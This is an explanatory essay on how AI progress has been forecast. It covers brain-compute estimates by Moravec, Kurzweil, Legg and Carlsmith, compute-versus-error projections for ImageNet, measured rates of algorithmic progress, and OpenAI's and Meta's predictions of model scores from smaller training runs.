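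Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, he describes a hundred trillion connections computing at once and gives a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations a second, or 200 per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations a second around 2023 and that one cent will buy the same around 2037. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book gives 2029 as the date for a machine that can pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. Kurzweil has also set a far higher standard for the 2029 machine, describing it as able to "do everything that any human being can do" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

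Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post reviewing his yearly predictions, gives a probability distribution for the arrival of "roughly human level AGI", which he did not define further. The most likely year was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg didn't derive these dates from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He thought computing power was unlikely to be the issue any more and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years learned models, such as the multi-layer networks then in development, would be powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex.

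| | Brain estimate, operations per second | Hardware for $1,000 | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | by 2030 | about 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s | by about 2048, for all skills |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | about 2023 | 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | none given | none given | mean 2028 |

Sources disagree on the date forecast in *Mind Children*. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reads the book's curves as crossing in 2028, but some later summaries give 2010, which was the date for the supercomputer.

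### Carlsmith's review

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The report considers four ways to make the estimate. The first adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The second, Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. The third uses physics to calculate the most computation that the brain's energy use could support. The fourth, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, is based on how much information moves around the brain.

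Carlsmith relies mostly on estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, and finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He gives Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computation would fully reproduce what a retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers.

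Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates both fall inside Carlsmith's plausible range, if one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP. This isn't much of a confirmation, because the range spans four orders of magnitude, or 23 years of progress if the computation a dollar buys grows by half each year. Some specialists' estimates fall outside the range. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* discusses Tim Dettmers's estimate that running the brain's algorithms takes 10^21 FLOP per second, which Dettmers considers too low and still out of reach this century. At the same growth rate, it would take 40 years to get from Moravec's estimate to Dettmers's.

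Specialists have done a good deal of work on how much computing power would match the brain, but they have described the uncertainty without removing much of it. Carlsmith says neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's 1988 threshold of 10^13 was the first to be reached. Several supercomputers had passed it by the early 2000s, and by 2004 so had a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that Virginia Tech built for about $6 million. In 2009 Legg wrote that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 FLOP per second. AI was far from human level in both years. In 2004 Moravec's company, Seegrid, was building self-navigating vehicles that ran on about a billion operations per second, which his scale equated with the intelligence of a guppy. In 2009, according to Legg, researchers were using weaker versions of those graphics cards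 to train large deep belief networks, an early kind of multi-layer neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors could.

The 1998 threshold of 10^14 took longer to reach. According to the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*, a $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer had passed it while Roadrunner, a faster machine IBM was to build at Los Alamos, was still being planned. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a single Nvidia V100 chip did about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost about $10,000. If speed per dollar kept growing by 50% a year, the same speed would cost $1,000 in about 2026. Graphics cards for games are cheaper per operation, so the true date may be earlier. Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, although a graphics chip reaches such speeds only on the repetitive arithmetic that suits it.

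Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much too optimistic. Extrapolation from the V100 at the same growth rate gives a price of $1,000 for 10^16 FLOP per second in about 2037, the year when he expected that much computing power to cost one cent.

By 2020, language models such as GPT-3 could write fluent text. Robots improved more slowly. In a 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells in Chinese, Moravec says that his latest robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he expected, back in the 1980s, that such a machine would do.

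### Running a mind and training one

All these thresholds are speeds at which a finished mind could run. A machine that fast still needs software to do anything intelligent. In modern AI, producing that software involves training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

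DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the same gap. Generating 100 tokens a second with it takes about 10^13 FLOP per second, which is Moravec's 1988 figure and the speed of Legg's PC in 2009. The model wouldn't have fitted in that PC's memory, and memory limits like this are one reason Carlsmith warns against reading his estimates as specifications for real computers. Training the model took about 10^25 FLOP. The 2009 PC would have needed some 32,000 years to do that much computation, and a supercomputer running at 10^18 FLOP per second, the speed Legg forecast for 2020, would need about four months.

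Moravec knew that training would take more computing power than running the trained system. In 1998 he wrote that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the training, and that the manufacturer would then copy the result into every robot. A machine 1,000 times faster than his figure of 10^14 operations per second would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, around a third of DeepSeek's training run, which is impressively close for a guess. But he didn't use this factor when he forecast a date, and he couldn't have worked out from the size of a retina whether the right factor was 1,000 or a million. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors later forecast the compute needed for the training run itself.

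### A good record or offsetting errors

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that anchoring on the brain has "a surprisingly good track record", because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to have done well relative to what their contemporaries would probably have said. Some evidence supports this comparison. Moravec reported in 1998 that many veteran AI researchers scoffed at his dates and expected the job to take centuries. When Legg published his distribution, a commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed with it very strongly.

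The dates also look good as of late 2026. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that by November the AI Futures Project was estimating that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would start in 2027. If that is even roughly right, the forecasts Legg and Kurzweil made two decades earlier will have been within a few years.

Still, a date can be right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Kurzweil's forecast is the clearest case, because his date for the AI may hold even though the hardware he expected in 2023 looks likely to be about 14 years late. Moravec left out the computing needed for training, which should have made his date too early, but he also assumed that nobody would spend much more than $1,000 on the computer running an AI, which should have made it too late. Matching DeepSeek's training run in three months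 would take nearly 13,000 of his $1,000 computers, and AI companies have been willing to pay for that and much more. He was also wrong about the software. In the 2026 interview, he admits that he expected programmers to design an AI's abilities module by module and hadn't taken neural networks seriously.

Legg's forecast is poor evidence for the method because he did not treat hardware as the main question. The earlier dates Moravec predicted, the mid-1980s and around 2000, came from the same kind of reasoning. A fair record should include them, though they aren't simply failures, because he had made them conditional on funding that never came.

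A more general objection is that matching a brain's use of some resource proves very little. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a computer to become intelligent when its power supply reaches 20 watts. Computation might be different because researchers use it to find methods. Legg argued that more computing power helps researchers find algorithms and also lets less efficient ones work. Moravec's history of the field is consistent with this. By his account, AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to run on from 1960 to 1990 and made almost no progress. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared when they passed 100 MIPS.

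If that is how it works, an estimate of the brain's computing power is a rough guide to when researchers can afford experiments on the right scale. It could predict a date to within a couple of decades. It can't explain agreement to within a few years, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, or 11 years of hardware progress, yet both men expected the hardware in the 2020s. In the 2026 interview, Moravec attributed his foresight to luck.

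## Image recognition: the compute needed for a given error rate

Researchers in image recognition, unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, had working programs to measure, and they scored dozens of them on the same test. They could plot error rate against computation and extend the line to error rates nobody had reached. They could also measure how much less computation a new program needed to match an old result, which became a standard measure of algorithmic progress.

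### The ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. A program learns from about 1.3 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "barbershop" or "pier", and researchers then test it on different photographs, usually a set of 50,000. Its top-1 error is the share of test photographs for which its first choice differs from the label. Its top-5 error is the share for which the label is not among its first five choices.

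The first winner, which was not a neural network, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with an error of 16.4% after training for five or six days on two graphics processors. Most teams then switched to neural networks. The competition's history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), explains that graphics processors and large amounts of training data let networks learn directly from the images, whereas earlier programs had relied on features that people tuned by hand.

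### Two forecasts for an error of 5%

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, asked what it would take to bring top-1 error down from 19.4% to 5%, a target they chose after consulting experts and earlier studies. All three worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They used earlier experiments that had measured how a network's error falls as its training set grows. For ResNet, a standard design for image networks, the fitted curve was:

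top-1 error = 15.0 × m^(−0.309)

Here *m* is the number of training images. With 1.3 million images, the formula gives 0.194, which is the starting error rate of 19.4%. Getting to 5% takes 81 times as many images. The network would also need 12 times as many parameters, because the number of parameters grows as *m* to the power 0.57.

The computation for one pass through the training images grows with both numbers, so it rises by a factor of nearly a thousand. One pass would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, based on the paper's figures for the enlarged network. If training took 90 passes, as was common at the time, the total would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Hestness and colleagues thought this might be close to feasible, since a hundred chips could complete a pass in under a day.

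Neil Thompson, who also studied computing power in chess and Go, and his colleagues went through 1,058 papers in five fields and compared each model's error with the computation it used. Few papers reported enough to do this properly, so they used two rough measures of computation. One was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which they had for 51 ImageNet models. The other was the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time, which they had for only 13.

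On the first measure, the computation needed rose as the 9th power of 1/error, with a 95% interval from the 7th to the 14th power. On the second, it rose as roughly the 14th power. The lowest error rate at the time was 11.5%, which took an estimated 10^23 FLOP. If the trend continued from there, an error rate of 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and cost about $100 billion, and an error rate of 1% would take 10^37 FLOP.

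The first of those steps multiplies the computation by 100,000. That matches the exponent of 14, so the estimate seems to be based on the 13 models. An exponent of 9 would have given a factor of about 1,800. Thompson and colleagues also tried a curve in which computation grows exponentially as error falls. It fitted the data about equally well, but put the requirement for 5% error at 10^36 FLOP. The two curves therefore differed by a factor of 100 million for a target a little under half the current error.

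Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with many more models. The requirement for 5% came down a hundredfold and the requirement for 1% came down ten-thousandfold:

| Forecast | Compute needed to halve the error | For 5% error | For 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, 2019 | 34× | about 10^22 FLOP | not given |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | about 16,000× | 10^28 FLOP | 10^37 FLOP |
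| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | about 1,800× | 10^26 FLOP | 10^33 FLOP |

(The first column follows from the exponents. For 2022 it uses the exponent of 10.8 that matches the projections. The revised fit to operations in the network has an exponent of about 12, or over 4,000× per halving.)

The 2019 and 2020 forecasts of the compute needed for a 5% error rate differ by a factor of a million. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, that is a difference of nearly nine years in the predicted date.

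Much of the gap comes from what each team plotted. Hestness and colleagues followed one type of network as it grew. In the 2022 version of their paper, Thompson and colleagues object that such studies can make scaling look too easy, because a steep curve may only mean that the small versions of a design perform badly. Their example is NASNet, a family of image networks whose computation rises only as about the fifth power of 1/error. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much computation as one of the largest vision models would have had an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any model at the time. Nobody had built one, which they took as a sign that the trend would not hold.

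This is a fair warning, but a trend across a whole field also mixes the effects of computation and better methods, because later models tend to use more computation and better methods. When Thompson and colleagues accounted for each model's year, the exponent rose from about 12 to 15.5, because some of the improvement they had credited to computation was associated with the date instead.

### What happened to the 5% target

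Progress was at first much cheaper than the 2020 curve implied. Google had trained Noisy Student, which had an error of 11.6%, for six days on a cluster of about 1,000 of its TPU chips. In 2020 it trained Meta Pseudo Labels for 11 days on a cluster of the same size and got the error down to 9.8%. That is less than twice the hardware time, where an exponent of 14 predicts a tenfold increase. In 2022 a model called CoCa reached 9.0%. The 2020 curve would put the requirement for that at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the revised one puts it at 10^23. (Both numbers come from fitted lines and neither is a measurement of CoCa's training run.)

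Then the error nearly stopped falling. In a 2021 IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Mind Matters (2021), Thompson and colleagues wrote that recent gains "might suggest" an error of 5% by 2025, though reaching it would take enormous computation and produce enormous carbon emissions. Yet CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* results page still lists CoCa first. A lack of computation can't fully explain the stall, because Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 10^26 in the revised forecast. Developers had better uses for a run that size than improving ImageNet results by a few points.

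The test was also becoming less useful. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that the best models of the time had an error of about 11% by the original labels but 9% by corrected ones, and human raters judged many of the remaining "mistakes" to be right. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), in which experts reviewed the remaining mistakes, cites an earlier finding that about 20% of the images have more than one valid label.

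In the most thorough correction so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images. They found about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images contain objects from several categories, so a correct answer may not match the label.

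By this count, CoCa's answers match the labels more often than the labels are correct. It must have reproduced some of the mistakes, probably because its training images have similar ones. A program that always named the right object would have an error of roughly 12% or more by the original labels, so 5% was never a sensible target. Neither forecast allowed for this, because both teams fitted curves on which enough compute can achieve any error above zero.

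Whether any model has reached 5% error in a more meaningful sense depends on which images are counted. EVA-02, the best model Volkov and colleagues tested, has an error of 8.6% by the new labels, but about 3% on images where the old and new labels agree. Two-thirds of its mistakes are on the 9% of images where the labels disagree, and some of those images are difficult as well as mislabelled. If the images with agreed labels are the right test, models have passed the target. In that case the 2020 forecast of 10^28 FLOP was too high by a factor of at least 20, since no known training run has used more than a twentieth of that compute.

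The forecast of about 10^22 FLOP looks too low. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the best model in 2020 had used ten times as much compute and still had an error rate above 11%. It is hard to be sure, though, because Hestness and colleagues assumed a dataset of 100 million images labelled in the same way as ImageNet, which nobody has collected.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

A forecaster also needs to know how quickly better methods reduce these requirements. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured this directly at OpenAI. They proceeded as follows:

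1. They trained a copy of AlexNet and took its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as the result to match.
2. They trained later networks on the same images, mostly from public code with its standard settings, and noted when each first reached 79.1%.
3. For each network they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes needed.
4. They took the cheapest network available at each date and compared its total with AlexNet's.

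The most efficient network in 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the computation per pass, or 44 times less computation in all. The computation needed halved about every 16 months over seven years, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Moore's law (the old rule that chips double in capacity every two years) would have given a gain of 11× over the same period. In Bio Anchors, Cotra used the AlexNet result as a starting point for estimating the rate of algorithmic progress.

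The measured reduction in compute depends on several choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. If its developers had stopped there, the reduction would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted how the later networks' learning rates fell during training. This barely changed the networks' final accuracy, but it often cut the compute they needed to match AlexNet by a factor of two to four. These choices matter little over seven years, since a factor of 30 still means that the compute needed halved every 17 months. Over one or two years, their effect could be larger than the improvement being measured.

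The method only measures progress made after somebody first achieves a result, so it misses the progress that made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown think this missing part may be the larger one. They suggest that reaching AlphaGo's level by enlarging an earlier kind of game-playing network could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation. This is a problem for forecasters, because the results worth forecasting are ones that nobody has achieved.

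Two other estimates for ImageNet show faster progress than Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a scaling law to published models and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The year trend in Thompson and colleagues' data implies a tenfold reduction every three years, or a halving about every 11 months. Both estimates use models at many levels of accuracy, whereas Hernandez and Brown used a fixed level from 2012. The difference may not mean much, since all three estimates fall within Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

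### Language models

Anson Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training text counts for more every year. Because training compute is about 6 × parameters × data, the two rates of improvement add up to the rate for compute. Using their preferred version, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

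Models grew larger in the same years that they improved. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, plots the models on a chart and notes that the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. The formula has to separate the effect of scale from other causes of improvement, and the answer depends on the form assumed for the formula.

Gundlach and colleagues questioned that form in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They ran experiments on individual innovations and found that a few matter much more in larger training runs. Two of these account for 88% of their extrapolated gain between 2017 and 2023, measured in logarithms. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. The other was a better split of computation between model size and the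 amount of training text.

For example, suppose an old and a new method are equally good at 10^14 FLOP, and the new one's exponent in the scaling law is 10% larger. The old method then needs (*C* / 10^14)^0.1 times as much compute to match a run of *C* FLOP with the new one. That is 2.5 times as much for a run of 10^18 FLOP and 10 times as much for a run of 10^24. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the measured advantage grows by 17% a year even without any new inventions.

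Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8, and that almost all of this gain comes from the single switch to transformers. If so, a forecaster who expects efficiency to keep improving 2.7× a year is also assuming that training runs will keep growing or that something as good as the transformer will come along.

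Estimates from the past year or so vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3× a year, based on how fast the price of a given level of performance fell among open models after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. Ho's best guess is now 10×, as described earlier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16× to 60×, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites a range of 3× to 60×.

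| Estimate | Result held fixed | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Forethought | text prediction, at 10^18 FLOP | 13 months | 1.9× |
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet error | 11 months | 2.2× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction | 8.4 months | 2.7× |
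| *The Price of Progress* | benchmark scores, from prices | 7.6 months | 3× |
| Hernandez and Brown | translation quality | 6 months | 4× |
| Ho, 2026 | general capability | 3.6 months | 10× |
| MIRI | a combined benchmark score | 2 to 3 months | 16–60× |

### Why the rates differ

How quickly the compute requirement falls depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match an early neural translation system fell 61-fold in three years, far faster than for images. But the level of performance within a task mattered less than they had feared. The compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, while the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a much better image network, halved every 17 months.

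The choice of starting model can matter more than either. MIRI's estimate comes from lines through the models that had used the least training compute to reach each score at the time. A commenter on the post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Without those two models, the commenter expects a rate similar to earlier estimates. The objection seems right if 60× is meant to measure how fast the best methods improve. It is weaker if the question is how soon others will match a new model with little compute, because the first model to reach a level may often use more compute than it needs.

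Comparisons between single pairs of models are especially unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. This difference reflects two companies using methods of very different quality at the same time. Treating it as a month of progress would imply that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 244 million in a year.

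Data explains some of the rest. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so better data could not contribute to the 44×. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict standard test texts. Training on well-chosen mathematics problems might help very little with that but could raise an exam score a great deal, so an estimate based on exam-like benchmarks counts better data as algorithmic progress. It also counts gains from training on text that a larger model wrote, without including the larger model's computation in the total. Whether to include these gains depends on the forecast. They reduce the compute a company needs to copy an existing ability, but a company trying to go beyond the best model has no larger model to copy from.

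Researchers also measure different things, such as price and FLOP. In one public contest, the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years. The price also falls when chips improve, when cloud computing gets cheaper and when engineers use more of the chips' capacity. Gundlach makes a similar point in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* about contests to train small language models quickly, where training time can fall even when FLOP do not.

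Estimates of algorithmic progress can agree without confirming one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares the 8-month halving from Ho and colleagues, a guess of 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*. The last two are equivalent to halvings every 6 and 7½ months. But *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of using models, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train them, and the two could easily fall at different rates.

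### Carrying a result over to another task

In every field Thompson and colleagues could measure, lower error took disproportionately more computation, and a power law described the trend reasonably well. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44× improvement on ImageNet mostly to techniques that are useful well beyond images, such as ways of keeping very deep networks trainable. They expect similar rates of improvement on other tasks that attract a lot of money and have made progress that everyone agrees on. They are much less sure about tasks without that history, such as some kinds of reasoning.

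An exponent measured on one task is a poor guide to other tasks. In the 2022 data, computation rises as about the 11th power of 1/error for ImageNet, the 16th for finding objects within a picture, and the 37th for picking out names in text (with a very wide interval). By Hestness and colleagues' curves, halving the error takes 9 times the data for image classification and about 36,000 times for predicting the next word. A forecaster who applied the image exponent to language would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI later avoided this particular problem for GPT-4 by fitting a curve to smaller versions of the same model.

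The total compute needed for a given error rate also doesn't transfer easily from one model to another. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, almost certainly took far more compute to train than EVA-02. Yet Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gets 22% of the relabelled ImageNet images wrong, while EVA-02, which was trained for this particular test, gets 8.6% wrong.

Every long forecast needs a rate of algorithmic progress, so this is probably the most tempting number to borrow. Over two years the choice of rate makes little difference by the standards of this subject, since 1.7× a year gives a factor of 3 and tenfold a year gives 100. Over ten years they give about 180 and ten billion, a wider gap than the one between the highest and lowest power-law forecasts for 5% error on ImageNet.

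## GPT-4: predicting a model's scores before training it

The ImageNet forecasters fitted curves to models that different groups had built in different ways, which added noise. A company can remove much of this noise by training small models with the same method as the large one it is planning. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and recorded its predictions before the model had finished training.

### What OpenAI predicted

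A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI checked this by fitting the simple scaling law, including its floor, to the final loss of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

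Since a loss doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, OpenAI also made predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The fitted law was:

−(average log of the pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model passes every problem 10% of the time and *k* is 0.25. Minus the log of 10% is 2.3. Increasing compute a thousandfold divides that by 5.6, giving 0.41, which corresponds to a pass rate of 66%.

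OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then predicted GPT-4's scores by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, was very accurate. The predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

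The method only works on problems that small models can occasionally solve. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it couldn't estimate lower pass rates. This restriction leaves out abilities that small models don't have at all, which are often the ones people most want to forecast. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so outsiders know how it compares with the smaller models' compute but can't turn the result into a requirement in FLOP.

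Larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $100 is a bad one, even if the bettor wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees examples in which the good bets all won and the bad bets all lost, so it may learn to judge by the outcome.

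OpenAI doesn't report predicting GPT-4's best-known result, a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored in the bottom 10%.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Meta used a more general method the following year. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts the largest model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with multiple-choice answers, in two steps:

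1. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured how much probability each gave to the correct answers. This gives a loss for the task itself. Meta fitted a line relating that loss to training compute.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss to the share of questions answered correctly. For this step it added the older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small test models.

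The large run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest test run. The forecast was only slightly too low. The second step required less extrapolation than the first, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute.

Meta didn't print its fitted constants, but Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did so for the same benchmark. They trained 16 small models and used them to predict the scores of two larger ones from the OLMo 2 family, made by the Allen Institute for AI. With *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, their formulas for ARC-Challenge are:

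loss = 702,975 / N^0.79 + 38.45 / D^0.20 + 0.65

accuracy = 1 − 0.78 / (1 + e^(−5.91 × (loss − 0.71)))

The smaller of the two target models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The first formula gives a loss of 0.012 + 0.116 + 0.65, or about 0.78. The second converts that loss into a predicted accuracy of 53%. The researchers' own prediction was nearer 51%, and the two differ because the printed constants are rounded. The model scored 61.5%.

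Both steps contributed to the error. The predicted loss was 7% too high, and the second formula would have predicted a score almost five points too low even from the true loss.

An error of ten points makes a large difference when estimating the compute a task needs. By the printed formulas, reaching 61.5% should have taken at least 130 times the compute that the model used. If compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast date is three years too late.

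It isn't obvious why Meta did so much better on the same questions. Including the larger Llama 2 models in the second step probably helped. The large Llama 3 model also scored near the top of the scale, at 96.9% after further training, where the S-curve is nearly flat and an error in the loss hardly changes the predicted score.

Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores on other tests well. Their predictions for both target models were within one point on MMLU, the exam across many subjects, and within about two points on three more of their eight tasks. The small models together used less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones. They also found that a task was harder to predict if a small model's results on it fluctuated near the end of training.

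These predictions are for questions scored by comparing the model's loss on each possible answer. When the model is instead shown all the options and must reply with a letter, models score no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so the scores of smaller models can't be used for extrapolation. The researchers could still predict the final MMLU score to within half a point with this format, but only by using results from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run.

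### How many tasks follow a regular curve

Studies that pick a few benchmarks with predictable scores could make forecasts look more reliable than they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On each of the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to read, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

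They also found that a task could be regular in one study and irregular in another. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down as models improved in one set of experiments but followed a smooth curve in another. The two studies used some of the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data seemed better for a task.

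The 39% comes from one set of models and doesn't measure the share of tasks that could ever be forecast. Some of the irregularity may be due to the range of models tested. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one of the two studies because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The trend was clearer in the other study, which had a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might overcome some of the problems.

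More recent work suggests that loss predicts scores well as long as the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that this holds across model sizes and even across designs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tests several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and finds that models of all sizes fall on a single curve relating loss to score. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. So a forecaster can't safely apply a curve from one company's models to another's.

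### Why progress can look sudden

Scores are hardest to forecast on tasks where small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

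In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets no credit unless every token is right. If it has an independent chance *p* of getting each token right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
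|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. On a test with a hundred questions, a model in the top row would probably score zero and seem to have no ability at all. (Tokens aren't really independent, as the three researchers acknowledge, but the approximation gives curves of the right shape.)

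They had good evidence that this happens. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the right option first. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule.

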